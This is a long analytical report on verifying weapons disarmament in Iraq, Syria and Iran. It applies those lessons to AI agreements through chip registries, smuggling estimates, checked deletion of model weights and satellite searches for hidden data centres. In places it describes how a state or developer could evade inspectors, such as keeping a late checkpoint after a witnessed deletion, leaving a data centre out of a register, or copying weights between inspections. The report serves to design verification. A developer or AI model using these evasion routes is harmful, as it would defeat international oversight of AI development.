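A material balance for a stock of weapons has three entries: what the state once had, what it used or destroyed, and what it still has. Inspectors could fill in these entries well enough for South Africa's uranium because they had good records and free access. In Iraq, they could not establish how much the state had destroyed. Syria gave them a false figure for what it once had, and in Iran they have lost track of what is left.

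### Iraq: destruction without a witness

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered the country to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. The new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) took on this work, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq declared part of its stock, hid the rest, and that summer secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden. It didn't tell the UN about the destroyed missiles and chemical weapons until March 1992. Until July 1995, it denied that it had produced biological weapons.

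UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent, among other items. These amounts were undisputed when war approached again in 2003, but what Iraq had destroyed on its own was not. Whether inspectors could reconstruct that destruction depended on what it had left behind.

Destroyed missiles leave a lot of wreckage. The inspectors dug it up, identified engines and other parts, and compared them with records of Soviet deliveries. In this way they accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had imported.

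Liquids were much harder to verify. Iraq declared that it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and had destroyed all of it in 1991. A soil sample can show that someone poured anthrax out at a site, but it cannot easily show how much, because nobody knows how far the liquid spread or how much of it decayed. In February 2003 Iraq proposed chemical and biological analysis of the soil to settle the question, both for anthrax and for ingredients of the nerve agent VX. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that his experts were not very hopeful that this would work. He added in March that even a good measurement of how much Iraq had dumped would not show how much it had produced.

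The inspectors therefore also estimated how much Iraq could have produced, much as they had in South Africa. Iraq's declaration of December 2002 left out some 650 kg of imported growth medium, used to grow bacteria, which Iraq had acknowledged in an earlier paper. Blix calculated that this was enough to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. That was an upper limit on what Iraq could have made from the medium, which might equally have spoiled in a warehouse. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, an UNMOVIC working document of March 2003, nevertheless recorded a strong presumption that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had not been destroyed and might still exist.

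The largest chemical discrepancy came from a single air force document. It indicated that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, whereas Iraq had declared 19,500. That left 6,500 bombs, containing roughly 1,000 tonnes of agent, unaccounted for. Blix warned the Council not to conclude that the agent existed, but he could not rule it out.

Iraq also gave UNMOVIC a list of 83 witnesses who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. By 7 March 2003, UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews, but only 10 had accepted its terms. The witnesses lived under a government that could punish them, so they would have given much the same assurances whether or not these were true. Workers were meanwhile re-excavating an old disposal site and had found eight complete bombs. Blix thought the remaining tasks would take months, but the American-led invasion began less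 than two weeks later.

The US-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country with captured documents, prisoners to question and no government to obstruct it. In its final report of September 2004, it judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that production had resumed. It thought Iraq had probably destroyed its biological agents too, but lacked the evidence to document this fully. American and Iraqi troops found roughly 5,000 chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, as *The New York Times* reported in 2014. All dated from before 1991, and many were corroded. Iraq's claim that it no longer had an arsenal was therefore largely true, but even an occupying power could not prove it completely.

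The Survey Group also learned why one account of the anthrax had never made sense. Iraqi scientists said they had poured some of it out beside one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and hidden this from the UN because they feared his reaction. The inspectors had been right that the account was false, but it was wrong to infer from this that Iraq was hiding a weapon.

Poor records are weak evidence of whether a state kept or destroyed its weapons. Suppose a state that secretly destroyed its stock has a 90% chance of having records as bad as Iraq's, and a state that kept its stock has a 95% chance. A verifier who starts at a 50% probability of hidden weapons would move to only 51% after seeing such records. Most of the disagreement in 2003 therefore had to come from what each government already believed.

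In the nuclear case, by contrast, the IAEA was able by 2003 to document thoroughly that Iraq had no nuclear programme, according to Kelley, who took part in the inspections. It had spent years establishing the full extent of the old programme and had removed tonnes of material from the country. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a comparison of the IAEA's work in Iraq, South Africa, Libya and North Korea, concludes that technical capability never limited these missions and that the key factor was the state's willingness to show compliance. This seems right for nuclear programmes but fits Iraq's anthrax less well. Iraq became more helpful in early 2003, but its cooperation could not recover the anthrax its staff had poured into the ground twelve years earlier.

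If an AI agreement required a state to scrap chips and it did so unobserved, the situation would resemble that of Iraq's missiles. The state could present the broken pieces, and inspectors could compare any surviving serial numbers with sales records. Deleting weights without a witness would be more like Iraq pouring out its anthrax, but with no soil to sample. A storage drive overwritten with random numbers looks the same whether it once held a frontier model or unrelated files. The owner could offer only logs and the word of its staff, roughly what Iraq offered.

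### Syria: a false starting point

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, shortly after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and, according to the Associated Press (2026), 26 locations where it had chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the convention, oversaw the removal of the declared chemicals by June 2014 and confirmed their destruction. Unlike Iraq's secret disposal, this destruction was witnessed, but the witnesses could vouch only for what Syria had declared.

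The OPCW soon doubted Syria's declaration and in 2014 set up a team to assess it. Syria later amended the declaration at least 17 times. Amendments are not suspicious in themselves, since South Africa also had to correct its first inventory. But South Africa's corrections reduced the discrepancies, while the unanswered questions about Syria accumulated. By the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved 7. One of the 26 concerned a plant that Syria said had never produced chemical weapons. In 2020 the OPCW concluded from samples and other information that Syria had made nerve agent there or filled it into weapons.

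International investigators also found more direct evidence that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017, about three years after the last declared chemicals left the country. Syria must have kept some of its stock or made more. The OPCW therefore had good grounds to refuse to confirm the declaration, but it could not tell from this evidence where to look. The convention lets any member request a challenge inspection, but none ever requested one in Syria.

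The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successors invited the inspectors back. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites beyond those declared might have been involved in the programme. Israeli aircraft had already bombed some military sites in the days after Assad's fall, and the OPCW's head at the time, Fernando Arias, warned that such strikes could destroy evidence and spread contamination.

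In May 2026, inspectors reached several of the most important undeclared sites in Syria. Abdulghany, the head of a Syrian human rights group, reports in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* that they recovered more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing it. They also found hexamine, a stabiliser that investigators had used to link government forces to earlier attacks. According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, and some bombs matched those dropped in 2017. The authorities arrested 18 people.

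Syria has begun destroying its chemical weapons again, this time with a better prospect of knowing what remains. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that the organisation had verified in August that Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). This was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In November the Syrian state news agency announced that a first chemical missile had been destroyed under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

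The undeclared munitions found in Syria show that its 2013 declaration, which Abdulghany calls a deliberate fraud, was incomplete. They do not show how many more the old government made, used or moved. The discovery therefore closes only part of the long-standing gap in Syria's accounts, although the UN's news service described it as closing the gap in *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026). Syria's documents may be more useful for determining the rest. In October, the state agency reported that Syria had given the OPCW about 100,000 of them (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). If they include production and delivery records, the inspectors could independently work out how large the initial stock was, as their counterparts did from the logs of South Africa's Y-Plant.

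To prevent the original failure, the OPCW would have needed such an independent figure in 2013, before it accepted the list as a basis for destruction. Foreign suppliers' records of chemical sales and early interviews outside Syria could each have provided part of it, though neither would have guaranteed success. It took a change of government to reveal the weapons, because officials could then talk freely and the new leaders were keen to expose the old ones.

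The corresponding failure in AI would be a chip register that omits a data centre. Inspectors could match every serial number on the register and watch the state scrap whatever it had agreed to scrap, without finding a discrepancy. If satellite images then exposed the missing site, the state could add it to the register and call the omission an oversight. A first register is likely to need some honest corrections, so a verifier would have to look at the pattern of corrections, especially whether the state reports omissions before anyone else finds them.

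Weights are even easier to leave out of a declaration. Developers routinely save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, during a training run, and afterwards they often train several variants for different purposes. A developer could declare the finished model, delete it in front of witnesses, and keep a late checkpoint that is almost as capable. The declaration would have to list every checkpoint and variant, and the verifier would need training logs to work out how many there should be.

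### Iran: an interrupted record

Iran's case starts from a much better baseline. By 13 June 2025 it had accumulated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% in uranium-235, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg (about 98%), and the IAEA estimated the rest from operating records. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount a state needs for a first bomb. At 60% enrichment, Iran's stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times that amount, though it would need further processing. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi also spoke of enough material for as many as 10 bombs, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities* (2025).

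Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that same day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and, by the end of the month, withdrew its inspectors for their safety. This broke its continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where an item has been, because inspectors could no longer return to check their seals. Inspectors maintain that record with seals, cameras and repeated visits so that they don't have to measure everything again each time.

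Attempts to restore the record failed. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, and by November the IAEA (2025) had inspected many of the facilities unaffected by the strikes. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded more information about the uranium, and Iran terminated the agreement the same day. In February 2026 commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The IAEA asked for access to check, and Iran answered that the complex had been attacked. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a second campaign, and inspections stopped again.

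By June 2026 the IAEA could not give any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. By November, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, and Iran still had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the IAEA had lacked continuity of knowledge for a year and a half.

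The IAEA never established a baseline for one facility, an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels.

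The record had also been weakening for years. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, quotes Grossi as warning in 2021 that his confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge was declining because Iran would not give inspectors access to their monitoring equipment. Since February 2021 the IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so it does not know how many Iran has. In South Africa, inspectors could calculate how much a known plant might have produced, but without a count of centrifuges the IAEA cannot put a firm upper limit on what Iran might have enriched at an unknown site since the strikes.

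Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also stressed that its information must stay confidential. The four Western governments reply, citing Grossi, that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from reaching the sites. Both statements can be true. An exact account of where a state keeps its uranium would help an attacker choose targets as well as help inspectors, so a government that expects to be bombed has a motive for silence even if it has diverted nothing. Iran's silence is therefore weaker evidence of diversion than it would be in peacetime, but it leaves inspectors just as uncertain about the stock.

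In principle the inspectors could repair much of this damage, because the uranium still exists. If Iran presented 440.9 kg in intact containers, they could weigh it, measure its enrichment and compare it with the old inventory. A partial stock would be harder to check. If Iran showed them nine tenths and said that the rest lay under rubble or had leaked away during the strikes, the missing 44 kg would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, enough for one bomb by the IAEA's measure. The inspectors would have to dig, sample and interview, as they did in Iraq.

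Removing the material earlier would have avoided the problem. Kelley recalls that the United States took about 600 kg of HEU out of Kazakhstan in 1994, and that even a single storage cylinder of uranium gas left Libya when that country gave up its programme. South Africa was allowed to keep its HEU because other states trusted it. Where trust is low and conflict is likely, removing the material is much better than relying on a record that depends on continued access. A legal right to return may not help much. The IAEA can in theory demand a special inspection, but Kelley argues that it has practically forfeited this right by hardly ever using it.

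A gap in the records would matter more for AI chips than for uranium, because recounting the chips afterwards cannot show what they computed during the gap. At the rate assumed in the MIRI draft, 10,000 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, so a data centre of that size could complete a prohibited training run if its logs failed over a weekend. The IAEA aims to check unirradiated HEU about once a month. A large cluster would have to be checked at intervals of hours, or its chips would have to keep records that survive a lost connection.

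The tolerable gap is even shorter for stored weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A 10-gigabit-per-second link could copy them in nine minutes.

### The case for destroying things under observation

Iraq would have avoided much suspicion by following Kelley's rule that nobody should destroy evidence before a proper analysis. If it had lined up its bombs in 1991, let UNSCOM count and sample them, and then blown them up, the inspectors of 2003 would have had far less to argue about. Iraq would have faced a few weeks of embarrassment. Letting inspectors observe the destruction also protects an honest state, which otherwise loses its only means of showing that it complied.

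Governments have had reasons to destroy weapons without inspectors present. Iraq wanted to conceal how much it had hidden. A government may also fear that foreign inspectors will learn weapon designs, or that rivals at home will seize the weapons if it waits. South Africa destroyed its weapons before inspectors arrived and was eventually believed, but only because good records of its uranium had survived. A government can usually protect its designs by letting inspectors see containers and measurements but not every component. The danger of waiting is harder to address, though sealing and filming the items would preserve at least some of the evidence until inspectors arrive.

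Syria shows the limit of the argument, because witnesses can establish that a particular thing is gone but can't conclude that nothing else remains unless they have a reliable figure for how much existed at the start.

The rule about preserving evidence is hard to apply to weights. Inspectors can keep a cut-up missile engine as proof because it can't be used again, but keeping a copy of a model would preserve what the agreement is meant to eliminate. They could instead keep a commitment, a short digital fingerprint calculated from the file, from which nobody can reconstruct the weights. They would also have to run the model before its deletion and compare its answers with those of the deployed system, since otherwise the owner could fingerprint and delete a worthless file of the same size. Monitoring has to be in place before anyone orders the deletion, because once a developer knows that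 a model must be deleted, someone could copy it whenever inspectors aren't watching.

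## Counting the world's AI chips

Chips are the closest thing AI has to nuclear material because, unlike training runs and files, they are physical objects that somebody manufactured, sold and installed. If a verifier could account for every advanced chip in the world, anyone training a forbidden model would have to use known chips, where the training would be easier to detect.

### A narrow supply chain

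Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the parts and machines they require. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. The Dutch company ASML is the sole maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. Fewer than 20 factories make leading AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for such chips is currently infeasible because it would be too large and complex.

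Frontier training also takes many chips. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A training run might achieve 40% of an H100's peak 16-bit rate. At that rate, training Grok 4 would take about 146,000 H100s running for 100 days.

Chips are in one way easier to account for than uranium. Inspectors have to measure uranium as gas, metal or residue, and in South Africa the error in measuring the waste amounted to enough uranium for about ten weapons. Chips are separate items that can each carry a serial number, so inspectors can count them exactly if the records are right. However, chips give off no radiation, and Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen ones to be hard to tell from other computers at a distance. A hidden cluster could also train one model after another for years,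 whereas a bomb uses up its uranium.

### Building the inventory

An inventory would begin at the factories. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a registry to which chipmakers would report their output, specifications and sales. Inspectors would compare the entries with factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large users. They could also count components, since Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* already treats processors, packaging and memory as separate inputs. If a factory under-reported its chips, the memory makers' sales records would show more memory than the declared chips could hold. Inspectors would also need to count defective chips, or a factory could write off good ones as scrap.

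The next step is to trace the sales. Chips often go first to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which builds them into machines for the eventual owner. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests giving every state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier and logging each transfer in a registry. An inspector could then follow a particular chip from one owner to the next. Without identifiers, the inspector can only compare totals, and a clerical error at one company may mask a theft at another.

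The owners then declare their chips. Under the MIRI draft, they report clusters above the draft's 16-chip limit to their national authorities, and the international inspectors would probably need those reports too. All owners should declare their holdings for the same date, because many chips are always in warehouses or in transit. Nvidia alone held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

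Inspectors check the declarations by visiting data centres and looking for a random sample of the listed chips. The sampling formula for hidden sites works here too. If 290 of the 100,000 chips listed at a data centre are missing, inspectors who check about 1,030 serial numbers have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If the 290 were missing from a world stock of 20 million, inspectors would have to check about 206,000 chips, or roughly 1%, which is a lot of work but feasible. Telling violations from mistakes is harder. If one entry in a thousand is wrong for innocent reasons, those 206,000 checks would turn up about 200 mismatches, of which only about three would come from the 290 missing chips.

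Finally, the inspectors subtract the chips that no longer exist. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years. The MIRI draft suggests that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody could repair them for use elsewhere. If 5% of a stock of 20 million chips failed each year, owners would have a million broken chips to present. If they had thrown away one in a hundred of those, the inspectors would have no proof of what had happened to 10,000 chips.

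The inventory is a material balance:

unaccounted chips = produced − declared − verifiably destroyed

The remainder includes genuine losses and clerical errors as well as any hidden chips. Declarations need checking before anyone subtracts them, because declared chips that don't exist make the remainder too small.

### What the public figures leave over

No government has carried out such an inventory, but Koopmanschap and Barten made a rough one in July 2026 from Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Of a world total of 20.2 million chips, they trace 15.7 million to named companies. Both figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents, so they are not counts of physical chips. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that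 further work could trace much of this, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

Seven American companies seem to account for all of the 15.7 million. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total, or about 14.3 million, at the end of 2025. The cloud company CoreWeave had about 850,000 and xAI about 550,000. Seven declarations could therefore cover more than three quarters of the world's AI computing power, and most of the effort of an inventory would go into the rest.

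A remainder of a million H100-equivalents is nearly as much computing power as the biggest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has 1.1 million according to Epoch AI. The remainder is only a rough bound, because "traced" here means assigned on paper. Epoch AI infers most of Nvidia's sales from Nvidia's revenue and typical chip prices, and divides them among customers partly from analysts' estimates. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most 90% intervals is about twice the bottom.

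In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping mistake in how it had subtracted Oracle's chips, which had inflated both the "other" category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. That error was as large as the remainder in which a secret programme might be hidden. Inspectors with access to the companies' own records should do much better, but they would still be subtracting one large number from another, so a small percentage error in either could be large compared with the difference.

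Someone who knows who owns a chip may also not know where it is. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database of data centres covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten had put the share at 15% of the chips in their total. The database relies mainly on public sources and concentrates on large sites, so most of the missing capacity is probably in ordinary, uncatalogued data centres.

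The stock of AI chips is growing fast enough to make any count outdated within months. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is a tenth of the stock at the end of 2025.

The uncertainty would differ between the two main parties, the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. If the world's stock were 20 million H100-equivalents, a 1% error in the American count would leave 144,000 uncertain, roughly what training Grok 4 would need. A 1% error in the Chinese count would leave only 20,000 uncertain, but outsiders know less about the Chinese stock. The US Federal Reserve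 (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because little information is public.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. Smuggling cases are the best available test of how well commercial records track chips that someone wants to hide.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

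Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up known allegations of chips leaving legal supply chains, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of black-market vendors by the volume each might handle, which gave 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both estimates depend heavily on press reports, and some cases appear in both.

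The most important and weakest input is the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI assumes this share is between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, and chose these values partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A share near 10% would mean far more missing chips than one near 80%, and Epoch AI says the evidence does not settle what the true share is. Two of the known cases make up about nine tenths of the alleged total, so finding one more of that size could change the estimate a great deal.

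One of the two cases concerns Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. The difference of 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's ownership was opaque and may include ties to China.

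In the other case, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its founders, with conspiring to ship servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, notes that the indictment did not name the company. If the charges are true, people who could check where the servers were going were helping to divert them. Inspectors therefore should not rely on a seller's records unless they can compare them with someone else's.

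Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that, in customs data for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but customs figures can also disagree because countries classify goods or record their origin differently. The American government was already worried about this route in March 2025, when Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

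Smuggled chips would complicate a treaty inventory even if China declared them all. An inspector who compared only totals could count the same chip twice, once under the company that officially bought it and again under its real owner in China. The number of chips unaccounted for would then appear too small, which could hide a missing chip. Checking serial numbers would prevent double counting, but the numbers could also help American investigators trace who supplied the chips. Chinese owners might therefore withhold them, as South Africa withheld its shipping documents. An agreement could make this less likely by barring inspectors from sharing the numbers with prosecutors.

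### From missing chips to training runs

To judge how much an unexplained remainder matters, a verifier can convert it into the largest training run it would allow:

FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

At 989 trillion operations per second each and 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The table applies the same assumptions to other numbers of chips. Its limits are the strict training limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list for existing proposals.

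| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of a 20 million stock | FLOP in 100 days | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 0.0015% | 10^24 | Limit in the MIRI draft |
| 2,900 | 0.015% | 10^25 | Limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| 200,000 | 1% | 6.8 × 10^26 | More than Grok 4's training |
| 290,000 | 1.5% | 10^27 | Limit proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 3.4 × 10^27 | Koopmanschap and Barten's rough remainder |

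A 1% error in the world stock is therefore enough for a run larger than any known in mid-2026. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP by counting alone, inspectors would have to account for all but about one chip in 70,000. Clerical errors would almost certainly exceed that margin. The requirement is even stricter under the MIRI draft's 8-bit assumption, because about 117 chips would then be enough for such a run.

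Counting works much better for a high compute limit. If inspectors could account for 99% of the world's AI chips, the remaining 1% could not reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. But they could reach it in about 150 days, and 80,000 chips could reach it in a year, so counting rules out a run of that size only if hidden chips can't operate undisturbed for that long. An inventory therefore puts an upper bound on how fast secret training could proceed, and the verifier has to judge how many months a secret project could last before someone exposed it.

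The ceiling assumes that all the missing chips are used for the same project, but many would be broken, lost or scattered among unrelated owners. The smuggled chips in China belong to many buyers, and the 290,000 chips in the low estimate could reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days only if somebody assembled or connected nearly all of them. Distance between chips is less of an obstacle than it used to be, however. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let several data centres work as one, which is a major reason they would track chips rather than buildings.

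### New chips and old ones

Chips that leave the factory after an agreement begins are much easier to track than the millions already in use. Inspectors can register each new chip where it is made and follow it to a monitored data centre. In an emergency, governments could stop production at the few factories involved. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as sufficient with today's technology. If it works, inspectors have to find the hidden chips only once, because nobody can add to the hidden stock afterwards.

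Their judgement assumes that each government enforces the rules at home. But a party to the agreement that has chips made on its territory could order its own companies to falsify their records. Epoch AI expects China's leading maker, Huawei, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even a few per cent of Nvidia's output could be hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, so foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to TSMC's.

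In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a census of older chips based on makers' records and any government registries. They would set a low threshold for registration because listing a chip costs little, and governments could later extend oversight to smaller owners. They doubt that a census could cover every chip or conclusively rule out secret government data centres.

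According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so chips less than a year old provided about two thirds of it at the end of that year. If tracking began now and growth continued, untracked chips would soon be a small share of the total. But a hidden training run depends on the number of hidden chips, which falls only as they break or wear out. If an agreement halted production, their share of the total would stay high too.

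Some proposals would have chips report their location. A chip would respond to signals from servers around the world, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay in each response limits how far the chip can be from that server. Scher and Thiergart think a secure version is at least two years away. The mechanism's main weakness is the secret key that identifies the chip, since anyone who extracted the key could respond from somewhere else. Engineers could add the mechanism to existing chips, but only to those they can physically reach, which excludes hidden ones.

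Forecasts differ on how long the opportunity to track new chips will last. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that concentrated chip manufacturing is coming to an end while the more advanced monitoring hardware still needs years of work. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, and Huawei's small output supports their view for now. A registry built on factory logs and serial numbers needs no new hardware, so it could start while there are still few factories to watch.

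### Chips outside the count

The figure of 20.2 million leaves out much hardware. Epoch AI's sales data cover only the five largest designers, start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, and exclude gaming processors. Older chips are slower but still useful. Nvidia's A100 has a little under a third of the computing power of its successor, the H100, so roughly 930 A100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

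Consumer chips would be harder to account for, because they are in private homes and offices and few governments would want to register them all. Aarne and Petrie expect that a census could reduce the computing power of unaccounted data-centre chips to a level comparable to that of marginal sources like these. A more exact census would then achieve little unless it also covered consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis but note that training methods which need less communication between chips are making consumer hardware more usable.

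Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so governments would have to lower the training limit over time to keep the same models out of reach. Suppose the limit is 10^27 FLOP and inspectors have reduced the unexplained remainder to 30,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about a tenth of that in 100 days. If developers learn to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, the same 30,000 chips can produce a model that used to require 10^27 FLOP.

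## Searching for hidden data centres

Anyone training a model with chips that are missing from an inventory has to install them in a building, supply them with electricity and remove the heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night, and almost all of that electricity turns into heat. Searchers can look for the building and its cooling plant, the heat, or the electricity use.

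### Buildings and cooling plant

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, with a large footprint and a flat, pale roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres lists three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Substations are a less useful sign in some countries, including China, because they are often indoors there. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a large building with only trucks and loading areas at its edges is probably a warehouse.

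Analysts can recognise most of these features in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground, but they need about 30 centimetres to count the fans on a cooling unit. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-metre pixels, which can show cleared land and new buildings. Searchers can therefore look for construction in the free images and buy sharper ones only for promising sites. Epoch AI found a group of Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, in roughly this way, although it already knew from a news report which county to search.

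The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images well suited to following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, so hints about where to look matter a great deal. For a government, the number of buildings is a bigger obstacle than the price of the images. One set of images of all of China would cost roughly $144 million at the lowest commercial rate of about $15 per square kilometre. The United States alone has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). If a program wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them, inspectors would have 5,900 false leads.

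Once analysts know where a site is, they can learn much more from images. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations. Images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, which covers a Meta data centre in Utah with room for about 151,000 H100-equivalents, points to coloured smears on the cooling fans, a sign that the fans are turning, and to cars parked at the entrances.

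Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number, type and size of its cooling units, and expects the estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The estimate can be badly wrong if one type of equipment is mistaken for another. Such a mistake once produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin that was far too small to use that much power. Some designs, including Amazon's standard one, have no obvious cooling equipment outside. A building of Amazon's design can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but for now a searcher who relied on visible fans would miss some large sites that nobody had tried to hide.

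Scher and Thiergart also think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, so inspectors would have to visit every undeclared data centre they found, or at least ask for its records.

### The 10 MW limit

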